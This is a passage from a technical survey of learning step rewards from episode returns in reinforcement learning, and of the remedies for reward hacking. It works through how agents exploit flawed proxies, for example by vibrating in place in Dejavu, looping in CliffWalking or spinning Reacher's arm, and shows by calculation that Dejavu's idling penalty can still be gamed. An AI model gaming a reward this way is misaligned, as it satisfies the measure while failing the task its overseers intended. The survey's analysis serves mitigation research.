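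Recovered rewards can have similar flaws even though nobody wrote them. A proxy for Ant that gets forward motion right but underestimates the effort penalty is misweighted, and one that is accurate only for gaits in the store has an error of scope. In the experiments, the true reward also dropped sharply with some proxies once the agent's network exceeded a certain size. A proxy that works with one agent may therefore fail with a more capable one, and a learning curve for a single network size can't rule this out.

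In *Dejavu*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) designed a reward to prevent a similar failure. They start with a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, then use SAC to train a small network that corrects those actions. The program retrieves a similar moment from a stored episode and rewards the agent if its next camera view resembles what happened next in that episode. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent could exploit this simple reward by finding a matching pose and "vibrating in place", but they don't report how often agents did so.

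Their final reward for each step therefore has five parts:

- 0.1 times the similarity to the target view
- plus 20 times the increase in similarity, if it increased
- plus 0.3 times the change in the camera view
- minus an idling penalty, equal to 20 × (similarity to the target) × (how far progress falls short of 0.005) × (similarity between the last two views)
- minus 0.01 for time

If identical views have a similarity of 1, an agent that stands still at a perfect match gets 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.01 = −0.01 per step. Without the idling penalty, it would get 0.09. Even with the penalty, the agent can gain reward by moving slightly back and forth. Suppose the target stays the same, and the agent moves so that both its similarity to the target and the similarity between successive views drop to 0.99, then moves back. It gets −0.20 for the step away and 0.29 for the step back, a gain of 0.09 over the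 two steps, because it collects the similarity reward twice but incurs the fixed part of the idling penalty only once.

Wu and colleagues tested the anti-idling terms on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The terms cut the average length of successful runs by 5.5%, from 167.4 steps to 158.2, but had no measurable effect on the success rate, which was 86.2% without them and 86.5% with them. Idling therefore at most delayed the robot in these tasks.

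### Causes and remedies

The cases have four main causes. Most of the evidence doesn't come from return decomposition.

| Cause | Example | Source of that reward | Observed with rewards recovered from returns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that merely accompany success | Reacher's spinning arm | preferences | not directly |
| States missing from the data | spoon behind the head | preferences | suspected for ARES in Swimmer |
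| Episode length under the agent's control | loop in CliffWalking | returns | yes, but without counts |
| Reward model that lags behind the policy | no isolated case | – | expected from the training loop |

Several causes can act together. For example, the Reacher agent exploited a feature that accompanied success, and it did so at speeds that were rare in the data.

#### Features that merely accompany success

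*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term *reward confusion* for a reward model that relies on such features. It compares this to CoinRun, a video game where the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. Those agents trained on the true reward, so the confusion was in the policy. A confused reward model could cause the same behaviour in every agent that trains on it.

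One remedy is to remove the misleading inputs. Reacher's true reward doesn't depend on joint angles or speeds. When Tien and colleagues removed these from the reward network's input, performance improved drastically, and it got worse almost in proportion to the number of such features they left in. Accuracy on held-out preferences changed only slightly, and across their experiments higher accuracy sometimes went with a worse policy, so a designer who chose inputs by this accuracy could choose badly.

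The designer also has to know which inputs matter. Generative return decomposition is designed to learn this from the returns, but it can't separate two features that always occur together. In a walking robot, fast leg swings normally accompany forward speed, so a reward network could reward the swings themselves. An agent might then learn to kick its legs in the air, much as the Reacher arm spun.

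#### States missing from the data

When an agent moves into unfamiliar states, the reward network still outputs a number for every step. One remedy is to lower the value of actions when the estimates are uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five estimates of each action's value and replaces their average μ with

μ / (1 + λ(ασ₁ + βσ₂))

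where σ₁ measures how much the five estimates disagree, and σ₂ measures the disagreement between three simulated people who rate each step. The constants λ, α and β set the strength of the penalty.

Singha tested this in grids with a goal worth 10 points and traps that give 4 points per visit but don't serve the true objective. In a 10 × 10 grid, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes, or about 43 times per episode. It had evidently found a loop like the one in CliffWalking. With the penalty, total visits fell to 274, a 93.6% reduction.

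The average reward fell too, from 165.9 to 1.2. Much of this drop was intended, since the traps supplied most of the standard agent's reward. But reaching the goal alone earns 10 points, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the cautious agent often failed to reach it. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports 10 trap visits instead of 274 for the same method, grid size and span of 100 final episodes. This is weak evidence from a simple environment with hand-placed traps.

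The formula also has a problem in tasks with negative returns. If μ is −10 and the uncertainty terms double the denominator, the score becomes −5, so the uncertain action looks better than a certain action worth −6. Singha shows that the penalty works as intended when μ is positive. In CliffWalking without the bonus, where every return is negative, the penalty would favour uncertain actions.

Under episodic feedback, nobody rates individual steps, so σ₂ isn't available. A program could instead fit several reward networks to the same returns and penalise the agent where they disagree. This would catch cases like X and Y in the small data set, if the networks happened to split the 2 points differently. It would miss errors that all the networks share, such as a reward for signed distance. It would also discourage the agent from trying actions whose returns could resolve the disagreement. The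 bonus of Efroni and colleagues instead sends the agent to uncertain episodes. A penalty therefore makes most sense once the reward is frozen, and a bonus while the program can still learn from new returns.

#### Staying close to a reference policy

Another way to avoid unfamiliar states is to penalise the agent for departing from a policy known to behave acceptably. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from such a base policy and requires the proxy and true rewards to be positively correlated over the states and actions that policy visits. It defines reward hacking as maximising such a proxy but getting a lower true return than the base policy does.

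They penalise the difference between the two policies' *occupancy measures*, the shares of time, weighted by the discount, that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Their preferred measure of this difference is the χ² divergence:

χ² = sum over state-action pairs of (new share − base share)² / base share

A state-action pair that the base policy rarely visits has a small denominator, so spending much time there incurs a large penalty. Language model training commonly penalises changes in action probabilities instead, which can miss small changes that have large consequences. A walking robot might alter each action only slightly and still fall, reaching states that the base policy never visits.

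A short calculation shows why the penalty can work. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and their correlation is r, then

gain in true reward ≥ r × (gain in proxy reward) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)

where the gains are differences in average reward per step from the base policy, with the same discount weighting. With r = 0.9, a policy that gains 2 standard deviations of proxy reward at χ² = 5 is sure to gain at least 0.8 of true reward. A more ambitious policy that gains 4 at χ² = 100 has a lower bound of −0.8, so it may be worse than the base policy. The higher the correlation, the farther the agent can safely go.

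Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, where the proxy rewards were hand-written, and in a language-model task, where the proxy was learned from human feedback. Penalising occupancy led to a higher true reward than penalising actions in all four. In some settings, they found it hard to tune the action penalty to prevent hacking while still letting the agent improve.

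The base policy is the obstacle to using this method with episodic feedback. An agent that learns to walk starts with random movements, and a good gait consists almost entirely of states that random movements never produce. χ² is then enormous, and a penalty strong enough to prevent exploitation would also prevent walking. The method would be more useful for improving a robot that already walks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* found a related limit. When the reference policy was poor, the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues did worse than correcting the reward.

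#### Episodes of unequal length

The loop in CliffWalking depends on the agent being able to prolong the episode. A time limit doesn't remove the incentive to loop, but it guarantees that a return eventually arrives. Without a time limit, a looping agent never gets a return, so refitting can't help.

A penalty per step discourages looping only if it exceeds the loop's average reward per step. In the example with 30 points for entering the cell, the loop yields 14.5 points per step on average, so Dejavu's time penalty of 0.01 would make no difference. Even in Dejavu's own reward, standing still at a perfect match would yield 0.1 per step without the idling penalty, ten times the time penalty.

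The proxy reward should ideally predict correct totals for long, bad episodes as well as short, good ones. Least squares does this if the data include both, whereas IRCR and ARES don't ensure it. No published experiment seems to have tested how much these differences matter when all else is equal.

#### A reward model that lags behind the policy

RRD, Diaster and the likelihood method should eventually correct such errors by refitting, but this can be slow. Suppose the store holds 1,000 full-length episodes and the program draws 40 of them during each new episode, following Xiao and Yu's update schedule. If the agent starts exploiting an error, it will run five or six more episodes before the reward model is even 50% likely to have trained on one that exploits the error. During those episodes, SAC updates the policy more than 5,000 times.

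Sampling recent episodes more often would shorten the delay. But no study seems to have tested whether refitting the reward works better than freezing it under episodic feedback.

Experiments with preferences suggest that the choice of episodes used to refit the reward matters a lot. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a hand-written proxy reward and adds a learned correction. In each round, the program trains an agent on the current reward, collects preferences between the agent's episodes and those of a reference policy, and updates the correction. Comparing the two sets of episodes helps reveal where the current reward encourages the wrong behavior.

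When the original proxy ranks two episodes wrongly, the program favours lowering the worse episode's reward over raising the better one's, on the assumption that agents exploit steps whose reward is too high. When the proxy ranks a pair correctly, the program tries to leave both episodes' rewards alone. These restrictions weaken over time, in case the assumption is wrong.

The tests covered the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks and a small grid in which the agent waters tomatoes. The grid's hand-written reward is flawed because all the tomatoes look watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler. The experiments used three random seeds and preferences simulated from the true reward. By the end of the preference budget, the method matched or beat all the alternatives in every task. After two corrections, it was ahead in three tasks and level with the best alternative in traffic control.

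Some of the alternatives also kept refitting to new episodes. One learned a correction without using the reference policy and still couldn't find a good correction after many preferences. Several others got worse or fluctuated as they received more preferences, because small changes in the reward led to large changes in behaviour. Keeping the reference policy but dropping the rule about where to correct made performance lower and less stable. Refitting alone therefore doesn't guarantee steady improvement, at least with preferences.

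The same approach could use returns directly, since two returns show which episode was better and by how much. In CliffWalking with a limit of 1,000 steps, the looping agent's proxy return would be over 14,000 and its true return −1,000. The direct route's return is 88 under both. The looping episode enters the cell above the goal about 500 times and the direct one only once, so lowering the proxy reward for that step corrects the looping episode's predicted return and barely changes the direct one's. Most exploits would be harder to locate, because the bad episode wouldn't repeat one step hundreds of times.

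## Experiments where the return is not a simple sum of step rewards

In almost all the experiments described so far, the simulator computed the return by adding up step rewards, so the methods' main assumption held by construction. Many real scores are not sums. Suppose an examiner rates each of three stretches of a drive from 1 to 5, and the grade for the whole drive is the lowest rating. A drive rated (5, 5, 1) gets a 1, and a drive rated (3, 3, 3) gets a 3. The ratings add up to 11 and 9, so an agent that maximised the sum would choose the drive with the worse grade.

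A method that learns from returns is given only the grades, so it doesn't make this exact mistake. If stretches rated 5, 3 and 1 are three kinds of step with unknown rewards r₅, r₃ and r₁, the two drives give 2r₅ + r₁ = 1 and 3r₃ = 3. So r₃ = 1, and the smallest rewards that fit the other equation are r₅ = 0.4 and r₁ = 0.2. These rewards reproduce both grades exactly, but they predict a grade of 1.2 for (5, 5, 5), which would really get a 5. An agent trained on them would choose (3, 3, 3) over (5, 5, 5).

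If the agent also tries (5, 5, 5) and (1, 1, 1), no step rewards fit all four grades. Fitting the two new drives requires r₅ = 1.67 and r₁ = 0.33, which predict 3.67 for (5, 5, 1) instead of 1. The least-squares fit is then a compromise that depends on how often each drive occurs in the data.

| Drive | Grade | Predicted from the first two drives | Predicted from one of each | Predicted from ten of (5, 5, 5) and one of each other drive |
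|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2.71 | 3.31 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 5 | 1.2 | 3.86 | 4.85 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The last column puts the first two drives in the wrong order. It describes an agent that has learned to drive well and filled its store with perfect drives. If roadworks then rule out (5, 5, 5), the agent prefers (5, 5, 1) to (3, 3, 3) and gets a return of 1 instead of 3.

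The grade becomes a sum again if the state records the lowest rating so far. The drive (5, 5, 1) then earns 5, 0 and −4. So whether a score is a sum of step rewards depends partly on what the state contains. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. If the state shows only current requests and deliveries, no reward based on state and action can express this. Their algorithms learn a small automaton that tracks the relevant history, a component most methods in this field lack.

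### Scores for segments

A score can also arrive several times per episode. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning with Bagged Decision Times*, describe a health app that sends several activity suggestions a day, which jointly affect one daily measure of the user's commitment to being active. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, study this kind of feedback in general and call each segment a *bag*. With 25-step segments, a million steps produce 40,000 scores, compared with 1,000 if each 1,000-step episode had a single score, so there is far more data for estimating the step rewards.

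They prove that if each segment's step rewards add up to its score, the best policies stay the same. This is return-equivalence applied segment by segment. The proof does not cover the examiner's four grades, though it seems to allow any kind of score. It assumes that the reward for a step is a function of its state and action, and no such function exists for those grades.

Their method, the Reward Bag Transformer (RBT), avoids this restriction. It assigns a number to every step and computes each step's reward as a weighted average of these numbers over earlier and later steps. The network is trained to make the rewards in each segment add up to the segment's score, and to predict the next state. The same action in the same state can receive different rewards in different segments. SAC treats this variation as noise, as it does Diaster's differences.

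Tang and colleagues tested RBT with SAC on four MuJoCo tasks and six from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated control problems. In the main experiments, the score of a segment was still the sum of its true step rewards. The table shows the true returns, averaged over three runs, when segment length varied between 100 and 500 steps.

| Task | SAC on the segment scores | IRCR | RRD | RBT |
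|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −115 | 215 | 2,601 | 4,898 |
| Hopper | 360 | 3,016 | 3,090 | 3,448 |
| HalfCheetah | −116 | 5,944 | 8,591 | 10,881 |
| Walker2d | 251 | 3,398 | 4,221 | 4,979 |

RBT had the highest average in all four tasks, and its results varied less between runs than RRD's. On Ant, its standard deviation was 293, compared with 1,229 for RRD. With short segments, RBT nearly matched SAC trained on the true step reward.

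When Tang and colleagues removed the attention layer that covers both earlier and later steps, performance dropped, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah. The true reward for a step in these tasks doesn't depend on later steps, so the layer isn't needed to represent it, but it probably makes training easier.

In another experiment, the segments had gaps between them or overlapped, so some steps counted towards no score and others towards two. With gaps and overlaps of up to 40 steps, RRD averaged only 331 on Walker2d, while RBT reached 5,202. RRD had reached 3,537 when the gaps and overlaps were at most 10 steps and some segments were shorter. Each score was still the exact sum of the rewards in its segment, so a violation of the sum assumption can't explain RRD's drop. The drop shows how sensitive these programs can be to details that the theory treats as harmless.

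Tang and colleagues also plotted RBT's rewards alongside the true ones for one Hopper episode with segments of 100 steps. The two curves rise and fall together within each jump, which a uniform redistribution could not produce. This is better evidence than a scatter plot that mixes good and bad episodes, but it covers only one episode from a trained agent, and they report no correlation coefficient for it.

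*EBaReT* (2025) applies segment-level redistribution to automated ad bidding, where successful sales are rare. It gives each step a share of the segment's reward proportional to exp(d/β), where d is the output of a separately trained network and β controls how uneven the shares are. The shares always add up to the segment's reward, even if the network is poor.

### Squares and maxima

Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, changed the scores themselves. They cite psychological research suggesting that people judge an experience largely by its remarkable moments, so a human grade for a segment is unlikely to be a plain sum. In their experiments, the simulator combined the n true step rewards r of a segment in one of three ways:

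- *SumSquare* adds up |r| × r, which gives large rewards more weight.
- *SquareSum* adds up the rewards, then multiplies the total by its absolute value.
- *Max* is n times a weighted average of the rewards, with weights proportional to e^(3r), so the highest reward counts for nearly everything.

Three short segments show how these scores differ:

| Step rewards | Sum | SumSquare | SquareSum | Max | Lowest |
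|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 1 | 11 | 51 | 121 | 15 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 9 | 3 |
| 5, 1, 1 | 7 | 27 | 49 | 15 | 1 |

SumSquare satisfies the sum assumption. Each step contributes |r| × r, which depends only on that step's state and action, so a network that outputs this number would fit every score exactly. SquareSum ranks individual segments in the same order as their summed rewards, but it can change the order of episodes. Two segments with sums of 10 and 0 score 100 together, while two with sums of 6 score 72, even though their total reward is 12 rather than 10. Max is the most severe test, since a single excellent step makes up for any number of poor ones.

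Their model, the Composite Delayed Reward Transformer (CoDeTr), predicts a reward for each step from the steps up to that point, and an importance weight from the whole segment. The predicted score is

w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂ + … + wₙr̂ₙ

where the weights add up to n. Equal weights of 1 give a plain sum. Tang and colleagues compared CoDeTr with RBT, IRCR, RRD, SAC on the raw scores, LIRPG, and the method from *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, which changes the definition of the Q-value instead of redistributing the reward. They used five tasks and segments of 5 to 500 steps. For Ant, they report averages over three runs, scaled differently for each type of score, so the numbers are comparable only within a row:

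| Type of score | IRCR | RRD | RBT | CoDeTr | RRD as a share of CoDeTr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 61% |
| SumSquare | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 8% |
| SquareSum | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 29% |
| Max | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 41% |

CoDeTr had the highest average for all three unusual scores and was about level with RBT for the plain sum. On Max, its lead over RBT is smaller than the standard deviation of either method.

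In the last column, RRD fell furthest behind on SumSquare, where the sum assumption holds exactly. This doesn't fit well with Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the older methods do badly because they depend on that assumption. RRD more likely did badly there because squaring makes the step rewards more uneven, which its training penalises. RRD was also well behind with the plain sum, so part of CoDeTr's lead in the other rows must come from something other than dropping the assumption, such as a better network.

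The comparison with RBT is hard to interpret too. CoDeTr predicts a score by adding up its attention layer's outputs, and RBT does almost the same. The main differences are that CoDeTr's attention stays within the segment and that RBT also predicts the next state. The 2024 paper lists RBT among the methods that assume a plain sum with equal weights. But in the 2025 paper on RBT, Tang and colleagues tested it on the same three types of score and presented its good results as evidence that it doesn't need that assumption.

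CoDeTr's weights provide more direct evidence. On Ant with 25-step segments, they stayed close to 1 when the score was a sum, but peaked at the steps with the highest true rewards when the score was Max. So, at least in this example, the model learned from the scores alone which kind of score it was given.

However, SAC trains on the attention layer's output at each step, not on these weights. That output is a weighted average of the predicted rewards over the last 100 steps. In the extreme case where all the weight falls on the best step, the segment 5, 1, 1 would get rewards of 5, 5, 5. The total of 15 is correct and the model has identified the decisive step, but the two poor steps after it get the same reward. So a model that correctly identifies which steps matter for the score may still not give a useful proxy reward.

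Neither paper tested a score like the examiner's. Changing the 3 in Max's formula to −3 would make the score depend almost entirely on the lowest reward, which would be a natural test for tasks where one serious mistake ruins the result. The longest segments with non-additive scores were 500 steps, so every full-length episode had at least two scores. A single non-additive score after 1,000 steps would be harder.

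### Letting a language model choose what to measure

RBT and CoDeTr have to learn everything about the score from data. Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reward*, instead bring in outside knowledge from a language model. Their method, LaRe, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives a description of the task and of what each number in the state means. It writes five versions of a Python function that takes a state and an action and returns several scores, such as the height of the robot's torso or the effort of its motors.
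2. GPT-4o combines the five versions into one. The program runs the result on random states and sends any error message back, until the code works.
3. A neural network, the *decoder*, turns the scores for each step into a single proxy reward. The program fits it by least squares, so that the proxy rewards of an episode add up to the return.

LaRe uses the language model only before training starts. After that, it is ordinary return decomposition with different inputs, and it still assumes that the return is a sum. The returns in the main experiments were also plain sums. LaRe would fail on the drive with the lowest rating, like any other least-squares method, because its code takes only the current step as input.

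#### What prior knowledge adds

In HumanoidStandup, the state is 376 numbers, which the code reduces to about six scores. Qu and colleagues prove that this reduction tightens the regret bound of Efroni and colleagues by replacing the number of state-action pairs with the number of distinguishable combinations of scores. In the earlier example with 500 state-action pairs, the first bound became informative after 250,000 episodes. If the code left only 50 combinations, 2,500 episodes would be enough. The proof requires that the true step reward can be calculated from the scores.

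In the X-Y-Z data, the three returns determine only that X and Y are worth 2 points together. If the code gives both moves the same scores, the decoder has to give each a reward of 1, which adds information that the returns didn't contain. But if the true rewards are 3 and −1, the decoder can never tell the good move from the bad one, even after the agent has tried XXXX, whereas ordinary least squares would correct its error after that one episode.

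#### Results

Qu and colleagues trained agents with TD3 on Reacher, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and HumanoidStandup, with five runs each. LaRe learned faster and reached higher final performance than least squares, IRCR, RRD and Diaster. Least squares did better with the language model's scores than without them. This is the most useful comparison because the two versions use the same loss and differ mainly in their inputs, so it shows that the choice of inputs matters.

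They also tested six tasks in which 6, 15 or 30 agents work together, either to cover landmarks or to catch prey. LaRe again beat the other methods. Here it had to divide the return among agents as well as steps, and its performance dropped considerably when every agent got the same reward at each step.

In both sets of tasks, LaRe's agents did about as well as agents trained on the true step reward, and sometimes better. Qu and colleagues attribute this to factors such as stability, which the language model includes but the true reward leaves out. This explanation is doubtful because the decoder is trained only to predict the return, not to reward stability for its own sake. The scores may produce a proxy reward that is easier to learn from. As with SpikeCredit on Swimmer, better performance doesn't mean the proxy is closer to the true step reward.

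Qu and colleagues report one direct comparison with the true step reward, but it tests the decoder's inputs, not the proxy reward. In HalfCheetah, the average correlation with the true step reward was 0.22 for the original state variables and 0.53 for the language model's scores. In HumanoidStandup, the figures were 0.20 and 0.49. In the prey-catching task with six agents, the average correlation for the scores was only 0.12. A higher average shows that the code removed irrelevant inputs, but not that it kept all the relevant ones. For example, a state with one perfectly correlated variable and 16 uncorrelated ones would have an average of only 0.06, yet a reward network could recover the reward exactly.

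#### Errors in the code

The program checks that the code runs, not that it measures the right things. Without this check, only 0% to 40% of the functions worked, depending on the task. But the check can't catch a mistake in an example that Qu and colleagues print for HumanoidStandup. The state describes the torso's orientation by four numbers, and the code subtracts the sum of their absolute values from 1. The score is therefore 0 both with no rotation, when the numbers are (0, 0, 0, 1), and after a half turn about one axis, when they are (1, 0, 0, 0).

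The mistake probably does little harm in this task, since the code also returns the torso's height, which matters more for the true reward. In a task where the robot has to face a certain way, the decoder couldn't recover the difference from this score. Refitting wouldn't help, because the code stays fixed throughout training. If someone noticed the problem, a designer could read the code and correct it, which is an advantage over a large neural network.

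The task description can also reveal part of the true reward. For HumanoidStandup, the description specifies safe control without excessive torque, and the true reward penalises effort. The other methods had to infer this penalty from the returns. It makes sense to use such a good description when one is available, but the comparison then measures the value of the description as well as the method. If the description is wrong or omits something that affects the score, the code may have the same flaw.

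### Reasoning steps in language models

A reasoning model's score of 0 or 1 for the final answer isn't naturally a sum over steps either, and *RREDCoT* handles it with RUDDER's differences between forecasts. To save compute, it forecasts by calculating how likely the model would be to give the reference answer if it stopped reasoning now, and how likely it would be to write out the reference solution next. It tests the quality of this credit against several attribution methods and against Monte Carlo sampling, in which the model continues many times from the same point and the share of correct answers serves as the forecast. This can show whether the forecast follows the model's actual chances of success, but not how well redistribution works for robots. In text reasoning, the text so far is the complete state, each new segment changes it in a known way, and the model can calculate the probability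 of any given continuation. A robot learning to walk usually has no reference solution, and its reward network can't calculate the probability of success in this way. Even for text, the forecast counts only the reference solutions, so it underestimates the chance of success when others would also work. *RREDCoT* concedes that the credits could be "nonsensical" if a problem has several very different solutions that the model might find.
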